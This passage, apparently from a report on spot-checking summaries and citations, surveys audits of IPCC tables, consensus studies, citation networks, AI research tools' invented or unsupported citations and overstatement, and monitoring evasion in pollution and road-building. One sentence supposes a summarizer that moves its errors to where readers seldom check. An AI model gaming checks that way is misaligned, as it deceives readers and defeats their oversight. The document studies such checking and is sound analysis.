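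PBL was not a complete outsider, because some of its staff had worked on IPCC assessments and it had supplied the wrong figure for the Netherlands. That figure, 55%, is the share of the country at risk of flooding, and only 26% is below sea level. A committee of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the investigation.

The IPCC's assessment ran to almost 3,000 pages, so PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) concentrated on one prominent table of 32 statements about the effects of climate change, four for each of eight regions. PBL's staff traced every statement through the layers of summary to the main chapters, and in many cases to the research cited there. They checked the whole table, so the results for it have no sampling error. But the table was not a random sample of the report, so its error rate can't be generalized to the rest.

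PBL found one error, which it considered minor. The table projected that 75 to 250 million people in Africa would face increased water stress by 2020, but the range should have been 90 to 220 million. PBL also criticized seven other statements, and three of the criticisms were major. For example, the table projected lower livestock productivity in Latin America, but the evidence was about cattle in Bolivia and Argentina. Another statement projected that crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50%. It relied on a source that PBL could not find, and the IPCC's authors had added it after the last round of expert review.

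Most of these criticisms concern overstatement or missing explanations, not misreported sources. When PBL asked the IPCC's authors about their reasoning, they could often reconstruct it, and PBL became more confident in the statements.

The two errors that prompted the investigation were in the chapters, not in the table. A less systematic check of the chapters found another serious error. Researchers had projected a 50–60% decrease in extreme wind and turbulence over African fishing grounds, but the report described this as a 50–60% decrease in the fisheries' productivity. A check limited to the 32 statements would have missed all three errors.

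PBL also objected to the selection of statements. The table listed African crops whose yields were likely to fall, but not those whose yields were likely to rise. The chapter on Australia and New Zealand identified six key risks and four key benefits, but the table mentioned many risks and one benefit.

Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for the chapters, replied that the authors had chosen the impacts that mattered most for policy. He argued that most of these are negative because human activity is adapted to the present climate, and because people can take advantage of benefits on their own but need governments to protect them from harm. PBL agreed that a list of dangers was useful, but thought readers should know they were getting one. It recommended a separate account of the full range of effects. This seems fair, since a policymaker could easily mistake a table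 of "examples of some projected regional impacts" for a balanced picture.

The IPCC (2010) soon overstated the audit's findings in a press release, saying that PBL had found all 32 conclusions to be well founded. PBL had written that the conclusions were "overall" well founded and that none contained significant errors, but it had been unable to trace some of the information in seven of them.

Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, objected that even PBL's own press release was milder than its report. He also thought PBL had mishandled the evidence on US hurricane losses, a subject on which it had consulted him.

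### Three thousand papers on the cause of climate change

In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) tested an aggregate claim on a random sample of papers. They searched a large database for papers on climate change published since 2012, found 88,125, and drew 3,000. Lynas read each title and abstract, with the authors' names, date and journal hidden, and judged whether the paper accepted that humans are causing global warming.

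Lynas and colleagues excluded 282 papers that were not about the climate itself, such as studies of public opinion. Of the remaining 2,718 papers, 845 endorsed human causation, 1,869 took no position, and four rejected it. They concluded that the consensus was 99.85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.62% to 99.96%. Leaving out the papers that took no position gave 99.53%.

Lynas and colleagues also looked for dissent that a random sample might miss. They scored all 88,125 papers using words that had been more common in sceptical papers in an earlier study, such as "cosmic" and "rays". Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, they found 28 sceptical ones, only one of which was in the random sample. The sample had four sceptical papers in 3,000, which would imply about 118 in the full collection, so the search probably missed most of them. As they acknowledge, the search and the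 sample together show only that there are at least 31.

The sample was easily large enough. Critics have instead concentrated on how Lynas and colleagues classified the papers. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023) objects that the main result counts silence as agreement. If only papers that endorse human causation count, the critics argue, the consensus is 32%, so the data show only that it lies between 32% and 99.8%. (The 32% is slightly too high. It includes 47 endorsements from papers that Lynas and colleagues had excluded, and without them the figure is 31%.)

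Lynas and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. Few geology papers, for example, state that continents move. They also thought it unlikely that researchers who doubted human causation would publish so many studies of climate impacts without raising the question. The critics call it "quite unlikely" that all the neutral papers oppose the consensus, and they accept that nearly all the papers that take a position support it.

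The critics' second objection is that abstracts can hide dissent. They chose 50 papers, many by well-known sceptics, that rejected human causation or its consequences. They rated the abstracts on the same scale and classed 54% as neutral or supportive.

We can estimate how much this matters by treating abstracts as a check that misses some errors. If abstracts reveal only 46% of sceptical papers, the four that Lynas found would represent about nine. The consensus, meaning the share of papers that don't reject human causation, would then be 99.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 99.2%. For 3% of papers to be sceptical, about 95% of those papers would have to show no scepticism in their abstracts. That is hard to believe, although the critics' 50 papers were not a random sample, and milder doubts may be harder to spot.

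They also found that two raters gave the same score to only 42% of these 50 abstracts. Lynas did all the ratings alone, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed with him. But the critics had chosen unusually difficult abstracts, and raters would probably agree more often on a random sample.

Lynas and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their data strongly support the claim that fewer than 1% of papers reject human causation of climate change, but do not show that more than 99% endorse it, which is how many readers would understand the title.

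### How citations can create false authority

Researchers can also seem to agree because they cite one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the citations among 242 papers that addressed the belief that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis.

According to Greenberg, three habits gave the belief more authority than the data justified. The first was *citation bias*, which meant citing studies that supported the belief and neglecting those that weakened it. The second was *amplification*, in which many papers repeated the belief without new data, which made it appear much better supported. The third was *invention*, which includes citing a paper that proposed a hypothesis as if it had established a fact.

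A spot check could easily miss the first two. If a summary cites a review article for the belief, a reader who opens the article will find the belief stated there. To discover how little evidence there is, the reader has to follow the article's citations back to the experiments, and then look for experiments that nobody cited.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's approach to research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The researchers mapped the citations in 51 follow-up studies of patients who had the surgery. The studies frequently cited each other, but a paper that questioned whether the surgery worked received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two popular claims about irrigation through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers looked for chains of citations that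 ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or didn't make the claim at all.

Citation counts alone cannot show bias, because older papers have had more chances to be cited. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a network study of swimming pools and childhood asthma, the most cited paper dates from 2003 and has 26 citations, 76% of those it could have received. A 2011 paper has only 11, but that is 92% of its possible total. Five of the six most cited authors worked in the same research group, which is a better reason to ask how independent the evidence is.

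Following a chain of citations takes time. To make this easier, *Micropublications* proposes a data format that links each claim directly to the claims and data that support it. Without such links, each step in the chain can add another error. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong and the errors are independent, a claim that passes through three citations has a 22% chance of being seriously misquoted at least once.

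## Audits of AI research tools

Published error rates for AI research tools range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as errors, such as dead links, claims missing from the cited page, or conclusions that go further than the evidence. Even two audits of the same product, Google's AI Overviews, put the share of unsupported claims at 11% and 43%, and both figures could be right.

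### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten older tools from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the tool, 5% to 18% of the links failed. The researchers classed a failed link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search invented 3% of its links and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13%. Some of these links may have pointed to real pages that the archive never saved.

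Giving more links does not necessarily make them more reliable. In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 per question and 4.2% failed.

A program can test every link in seconds, so readers don't need to sample for broken ones. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program and let them correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each model. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. Readers' time is better spent checking those links and reading what the working pages say.

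### Claims missing from the cited page

A working link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources chatbots cited supported their medical answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, even models that looked up sources before answering gave valid links that didn't fully support their answers.

AI Overviews are the summaries by Google's Gemini models that appear above ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by entering trending searches, about half of them on sports. They used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases the pages didn't address the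 claim, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

The true rate could be lower, because the researchers couldn't read videos or social media posts, and YouTube was the most frequently cited site. It could also be higher. People rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the 100 were for claims Grok had marked as clearly supported, which make up 85% of all claims. Grok's rating was too favorable for one of those 20. If one in 20 claims in that group were actually unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15%.

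In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited the same product in September 2026 with 3,611 health questions, many of them long and complicated. They used HallOumi, a model built for checking text against sources, and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

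This doesn't show that AI Overviews are worse on health or that they declined over the summer. The questions were harder and the checker was different. Agnoli and colleagues also required each statement to be supported by a page cited for it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

The rate also depends on whether the auditor counts claims or whole answers. The overviews in the first audit contained 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The AI company Oumi counted whole answers and found unsupported facts in about half of them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi tested 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of answers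 that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that nobody could verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study has "serious holes".

As that result suggests, an answer's accuracy is separate from how well its citations support it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health answers against checklists written by physicians and found no relationship between an answer's grade and its citation support. Answers with no citations did about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes the answer from what it learned in training and then finds pages to go with it. If so, a claim that fails the check may still be true. That is less reassuring for a claim like "most studies find X", which is about the sources themselves.

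In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) asked four deep-research tools, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, to produce investment reports on large American companies. They then used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to compare each claim with its cited source.

| Tool and model | Supported | Missing from the source | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
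| OpenAI (o3) | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The last column covers links that didn't open, pages whose contents keep changing, and links too general to contain the claim. OpenAI's tool did best here, but it came last of the four tools in the citation scores Haque and colleagues list from a general test called DeepResearch Bench. It scored 78, and Perplexity came first with 90.

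Benchmarks also use two different citation scores. *Citation precision* is the share of a report's citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and *citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one. A tool that cites rarely but carefully has high precision and low recall. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues measured both scores in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) for AI-Q, an open-source tool from Nvidia, on 50 DeepResearch Bench questions. Its precision was 88% and its recall was 65%, so two accurate descriptions of the same reports could give very different impressions depending on which score they used.

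Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, suggest that relevant-looking citations fail to support a claim because search software often ranks papers by how similar their wording is to the claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no reduction.

In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 about the magnetic structure of 18 materials. When the model answered from memory, 17% of the papers it cited had abstracts that contradicted its claim, not counting papers that didn't exist or had no abstract. The figure was 7% when the model could search four databases and read papers.

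### Conclusions that go too far

All these audits compare individual claims with sources. Singha Roy and colleagues instead measured overstatement, which they call smoothing, in the main conclusions of AI reports. Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges and conditions attached to them.
2. One AI agent goes through every document the report cites and collects evidence for each conclusion. A second agent goes through the same documents looking for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
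3. A model lists the topics on which these documents bear on the conclusion, and merges duplicates.
4. It sorts all the evidence by topic, so that findings for and against the same point sit side by side.
5. GPT-5 reads the sorted evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the overstatement is material, and 4 or more that it is severe.

One report, for example, concluded that generating images piece by piece, the way language models generate words, looked more promising than the rival method behind Stable Diffusion. The first agent found support in a paper where people preferred images from a model called Emu3 to those from a Stable Diffusion model. The second agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than that model on a different test. A checker who counted papers for and against the conclusion would have had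 to count this one as either for or against, although it contained evidence for both.

The second agent also collects evidence for limitations already stated in the conclusion, such as varying results, but labels it separately so that it doesn't count against the conclusion.

Singha Roy and colleagues applied this to seven tools, using 125 questions that required combining many sources. They picked the questions from four collections: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The next table gives each tool's lowest and highest rates across the four collections, for about 5,700 conclusions in all.

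| Tool | Materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

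Gemini wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, between 31 and 49 on average. That gives the second agent more places to find a contrary result, which could inflate the score. But among reports by the same tool, the number of documents had almost no relationship with the score. QUEST also overstated most of its conclusions, even though it used only about ten documents per report.

The phrasing of a question also seems to matter. The tools overstated more when asked which of two approaches looks more promising, since having to choose one may lead them to drop qualifications. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect. Some conclusions were worded too strongly. One stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differs between institutions, but the cited papers showed that it reduces the problem and that performance still falls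 as the differences grow.

The tools often cited documents they had not opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited on ResearcherBench, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts from search results. Luna's extracts were typically under 600 characters long, and qualifications tend to come later in a paper than that. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models rewrite their reports, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both.

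| Materially overstated conclusions | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Someone using an AI tool can do the same by uploading the papers and asking the tool to state the conditions that apply to each conclusion. Even then, about one in eight of Luna's conclusions and a quarter of Sonnet 5's were materially overstated.

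### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5 produced the scores, so Singha Roy and colleagues compared some of them with human scores for 73 conclusions. Two people had scored these conclusions without knowing which tool had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first person 56% of the time and came within one point 93% of the time, nearly as close as the two people came to each other.

The comparison gives less support for GPT-5's line between minor and material overstatement. The first person gave a score of 3 or higher to 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high. If that rate held for every tool, at least 58% of Gemini's conclusions on ResearcherBench and 17% of Sol's would still be materially overstated, not counting any that GPT-5 missed. The exact percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the large gaps between tools.

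The ranking may also be biased, because GPT-5 comes from the same company as Luna and Sol, the two tools with the best scores. Seventy-three conclusions spread over seven tools are too few to tell whether GPT-5 grades that company's tools more leniently.

A second test examined the evidence that the two agents collect. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their ResearcherBench reports without searching the web, and GPT-5 graded the results against that benchmark's criteria. With no new material, the grades rose by about one point or less out of 100. With the agents' evidence, they rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, at least as much as with the full documents. So the agents find things that matter to a good report, but the test did not check whether a score of 3 should have been a 2.

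Some evidence suggests that people overstate less than language models do. In a 2025 study cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly.

### Why an overstated claim passes a source check

Suppose that in version C the 42 supporting trials enrolled only patients with severe disease. A reader opens one of these trials and asks, "Does this source support the claim that the treatment works?" The natural answer is yes, because the treated patients did better than the untreated ones, and the trial does make it more likely that the treatment works in general. The reader could check all 42 trials this way and answer yes each time, because the question doesn't draw attention to who the patients were.

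A stricter check that required the trial to justify the claim by itself would reject good summaries along with bad ones, because no single trial can justify a claim about most studies.

A better question is, "What conditions or contrary results in this source does the claim omit?" The second agent in SmoothScore looks for these omissions. The answer is a short note instead of a yes or no, and in version C the note for every supporting trial would be "severe disease only".

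One such note isn't enough to show overstatement, since other trials may have included milder cases. But if half of the 42 supporting trials had enrolled a broader group of patients, the chance that five drawn at random were all restricted to severe disease would be 2.4%. Five such notes from randomly drawn trials are therefore good evidence that most of the support comes from severe cases.

Contrary results are harder to find because they may appear in only some of the papers. Suppose instead that all the trials included mild cases, but only 14 of the 42 reported on them separately, and those 14 found no benefit. Six random checks would have a 93% chance of including at least one of those 14 papers. But such results are often in a table near the end, and if the reader notices them only half the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to 67%.

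This question also produces more false alarms than a comparison with the source table, because almost every paper states some limits and a reader can find an omission in any summary. The test in SmoothScore is whether an omission changes the central message. A reader can apply a similar test by asking whether anyone would act differently if the condition were restored. A condition such as "only in severe disease" easily passes, while "only in Danish hospitals" may not.

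Some overstatement goes undetected even with the better question. If the summarizer left out 90 studies, their conditions and results don't appear in anyone's notes. SmoothScore has the same limitation, because both agents read only the documents that the report cites. A trial's paper may also omit a condition, such as the exclusion of patients who reacted badly in an earlier phase.

Some conclusions combine several sources, like the one in the AI report about three techniques for saving computation. A paper on the first technique may contain nothing that contradicts the conclusion, because it doesn't cover the other two. To check such a conclusion, the reader needs to find at least one source that tested the whole combination, and if there is none, the conclusion is the summarizer's own guess.

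### Whether the conclusion follows the balance of the sources

A summary can also fail because its conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues tested this in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) by changing the evidence and checking whether the conclusion changed.

The first test used film reviews. For films that had divided the critics, researchers deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, and did the same with the negative ones. A good summary should become more negative as the positive reviews disappear. The models' summaries generally changed less than the reviews did. For GPT-4, the best model overall, the correlation between the tone of the summary and the share of positive reviews was 0.90 with the original reviews but 0.68 with the altered sets. Reordering the same reviews also changed the tone, although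 order shouldn't matter.

DeYoung and colleagues then tried medical reviews, removing trials so that the combined result should flip between a significant effect and no significant effect. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% for the original sets of trials. This part of the study is weaker because a program classified each summary's conclusion, and even for summaries written by people, its classifications matched the statistics only 69% of the time. The altered reviews also all contained conflicting trials, which makes them harder to summarise. The researchers wondered, too, whether the models did better on the original reviews because they had memorised some of them during training.

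GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later work has tested newer tools for related problems. Rasheed and colleagues describe an audit called DeepTRACE, in which deep-research tools often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debated questions. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that one misleading document could lead to a false conclusion in the final report. Both results are what one would expect from tools that don't weigh their sources properly, though neither came from changing the balance of the evidence step by step.

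A reader can adapt DeYoung and colleagues' test without opening any papers. In the example, the reader would delete 24 of the 42 supporting entries from the source table, leaving 18 on each side, and ask the tool in a new session what the studies show. If the tool still answers that most of them support the treatment, its conclusion doesn't come from the table. A correct answer shows that the tool can count the entries, but the entries themselves may still be wrong.

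### Where the errors cluster

If errors are more common in some parts of a report, a reader can find them with fewer checks by starting there. The most detailed evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who studied three open-source tools in which separate AI agents read web pages, combine them into notes and write the report. They compared a sample of each agent's sentences or excerpts with the material that agent had received, so they didn't count errors it had inherited. They counted missing and incomplete citations as errors, as well as invented claims.

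| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents made few mistakes when handling one page at a time, but many when combining pages. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, was worse at summarising single pages and often attached invented statistics to real sources in its final reports. The error rates are approximate because the AI judge's labels matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

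An entry in a source table summarizes one source, which is the kind of text that AI tools get right most often. If a tool misreported entries at MS-Agent's rate of 0.9%, a table of 60 would contain no errors 58% of the time, and the reader's checks would almost always find none. The conclusion, which combines all 60 entries, could still be badly wrong. At TrajectoryKit's rate of 14.9%, the table would contain about nine errors, and 12 random checks would find at least one 89% of the time. Checking entries is therefore a good way to catch a weak tool, but with a strong one the reader should spend more of the time checking the conclusions.

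It also suggests having the tool work from excerpts. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with excerpts from the cited pages, its citation recall rose from 65% to 70% and its precision from 88% to 94%.

Spot checks can also focus on numerical claims, which are quicker to verify than descriptive ones. In the investment reports, all four tools did worse on claims that depended on a figure than on descriptive claims. Perplexity's sources failed to confirm 26% of its numerical claims and 11% of its descriptive ones. At those rates, checking six numerical claims would find at least one problem 84% of the time, compared with 51% for six descriptive claims.

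Error rates can also vary by subject. Rao and colleagues found that 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in medicine and 4% in mathematics. Difficulty made a smaller difference in Agnoli and colleagues' study, where HallOumi's uncorrected rate of support fell from 52% for the simplest health questions to 46% for the most complex. A source's reputation is a less useful guide, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the websites an AI Overview cited had little to do with whether they supported its claims. Checking only the dubious-looking sites would therefore miss many of the errors.

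One error can also lead to others. Hirsch and colleagues traced some mistakes in final reports to a single invented claim that later agents had copied accurately. A reader who finds a misreported source should therefore check every other sentence that cites it.

If the tool logs the pages it opened, the reader can separately sample the sources it didn't open. The summaries of those sources probably contain more errors, although Singha Roy and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

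These audits sort errors by topic, type of claim and stage of writing. They give no reason to favor the beginning or end of a source list, so the reader should still choose sources at random within each group. Some checks should also go to the groups that look safe, since a summarizer optimizing to pass the checks would move its errors there.

Checking a larger share of some groups than of others makes the raw error rate misleading. Suppose a table has 50 numerical and ten descriptive entries. A reader checks ten numerical entries and finds three errors, then checks five descriptive entries and finds none. The raw error rate is 3 in 15, or 20%. But numerical entries make up five-sixths of the table, so the better estimate is five-sixths of 30%, or 25%.

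## How people choose what to check, and how the checked respond

The auditors in the last two sections usually picked sources by a rule and compared them with the writer's claims. Ordinary readers rarely open a source, and when they do, they often do so for reasons that have little to do with finding errors.

### How often people open a source

The most direct figures for AI summaries come from browsing records. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software during March 2025. The panel made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview.

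The 1% may be a little low, because the researchers reran the searches in April, counted only the first three sources in each overview, and looked only at the next page each person visited. But many of those clicks were probably not checks, since people also open a source to read more or to buy something.

Even if every click were a careful check of a random source, and a fifth of the sources were misreported, as in version A, only about one visit in 500 would turn up an error. Under the deterrence condition derived earlier, the summarizer would then have to lose about 500 times as much from getting caught as it gains from a distortion that nobody notices.

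People check more when someone asks them to judge an answer, though still not much. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a study in which 12 undergraduates put set questions to nine chatbots and assessed the accuracy of the answers, with instructions that didn't mention references. The rates at which students clicked on references or hovered over them with the mouse, often to see a preview, stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The students often accepted answers without looking at the references, even from Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy when the researchers collected them in July 2025. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low overall rate fits the browsing data.

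Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference. Many more people checked than the browsing records above would suggest, probably because they knew about the tracking, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

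Even the keen checkers seldom used the chatbot's sources. Its links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited, so nearly all the checking was done by searching for the answer again. That is a sensible way to check a single fact. For a claim like "most studies find X", a new search might turn up the studies missing from version B, but it can't show whether the summarizer misreported a study it did list. In this experiment, people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but people who visited more non-AI websites were not. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so ordinary searching may work better for other questions.

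Citations can also reassure people even when they are invalid. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which a representative sample of 4,927 American adults rated answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Adding reference links to an AI answer raised people's trust in it, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. People could click on the links, and those who saw links did click more. Some may have noticed a bad link without lowering their rating, so the result doesn't show how many bad links went unnoticed. It does suggest that a company tuning its tool on users' ratings has a reason to add links but little reason to make sure they work.

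### Which sources they open

In the largest study of what readers open, *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how people used references in English Wikipedia for four weeks in autumn 2018 and four weeks in spring 2019, excluding anyone who edited articles. In the spring period, readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones). Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% received no clicks in those four weeks.

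Readers clicked disproportionately on references near the top of an article and, to a lesser extent, on those near the bottom. They also preferred recent sources and ones about births, deaths and marriages. In articles on science and technology, they were more likely to click on a reference that contained the word "free" or "pdf" and less likely to click on one that mentioned JSTOR or Wiley, whose papers are often behind a paywall. These preferences are weak. A model that used the wording of references and the sentences citing them did only slightly better than chance at telling which ones readers had clicked.

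Length had a clearer effect. When Piccardi and colleagues matched short and long articles by topic, popularity and number of references, readers clicked on a reference in 0.68% of views of the short articles and 0.27% of views of the long ones. Articles that grew between the two periods also got fewer clicks per view afterwards. Spot-checking needs the opposite pattern, because finding a fixed number of false claims takes more checks in a longer document.

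The likely explanation is that people click when an article doesn't contain what they came for. Many clicks are therefore searches for more information, so the true rate of checking is probably even lower.

A low rate of clicking on references matters less for Wikipedia than for AI reports, because many people read the same Wikipedia page. At the overall rate, an article with 1,000 views has about a 95% chance of at least one click on a reference, and a reader who finds an error can correct it for everyone. An AI report often has only one reader, so nobody checks it if that person doesn't.

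As calculated earlier, uneven checking can miss most distortions if they are concentrated in sources that readers avoid checking. Two field studies show how people behave when they know what a check will cover.

### Pollution between monitoring days

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep small particles in the air below a legal limit. Measuring particles is expensive, so many monitoring sites operate only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the cycle.

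The air was 1.6% dirtier on days without monitoring, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was larger when the county had more at stake. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's readings were above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they were far below it.

Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the obvious explanation. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared. The size of the gap is less certain, because the satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures particles in the whole column of air rather than at ground level.

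Most of the gap came from cuts in pollution on monitored days, with little sign that the pollution moved to the other five days. Local governments probably contributed to these cuts. Many issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad, and these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day.

The monitors gave correct readings for the days they covered. But suppose a city is monitored one day in six, and it cuts pollution by 7% on those days and does nothing on the others. Its recorded average falls by 7%, while its true average falls by only about 1.2%. If the monitoring days were unpredictable, cutting pollution by the same amount on one day in six would lower both averages by about 1.2%. Similarly, a reader who always checks the first few references in a report could find them accurate and wrongly assume that the rest are too.

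The EPA chose a fixed cycle because random dates would have been costly to administer. Checking more often also helps. The gap around sites that operated every third day was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found a response at the sites far from any daily monitor. Daily monitoring eliminated the gap, but the EPA estimated that it cost about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for the six-day schedule.

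Random dates would not solve the problem if local governments could skip a measurement. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government had issued an air-quality alert. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Nobody appears to have repeated the original six-day study, so the evidence for strategic timing comes largely from one group of researchers.

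A source that readers can't open has the same effect as a monitor that is switched off, and readers can run a similar test on it. Suppose they can't open 12 of the 60 studies in our example, and all 12 are in the supporting column. If availability had nothing to do with the findings, this would happen less than 1% of the time. That would be a good reason to track down a few of the 12 before trusting the count, though it wouldn't prove that the summarizer had invented anything, because favourable trials might appear more often in expensive journals.

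### Audits of village roads

Pollution monitors check the same thing on a fixed schedule. Auditors usually have more freedom, but the people they audit can still learn what they tend to examine. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. The projects cost about $8,900 on average, and each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction began that they were certain to be audited.

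To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. After construction, engineers dug ten small holes at random places in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The villages did not know this survey was coming. Olken's team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft.

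About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19% in the audited villages. The reduction was about eight or nine percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but in one it was only five and not statistically significant. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs.

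Officials who were certain to be audited still left a fifth of the money unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or an incomplete expenses ledger, and very few could have supported a prosecution. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of an audit was 100%, but the chance that it would expose theft and lead to a penalty was much lower.

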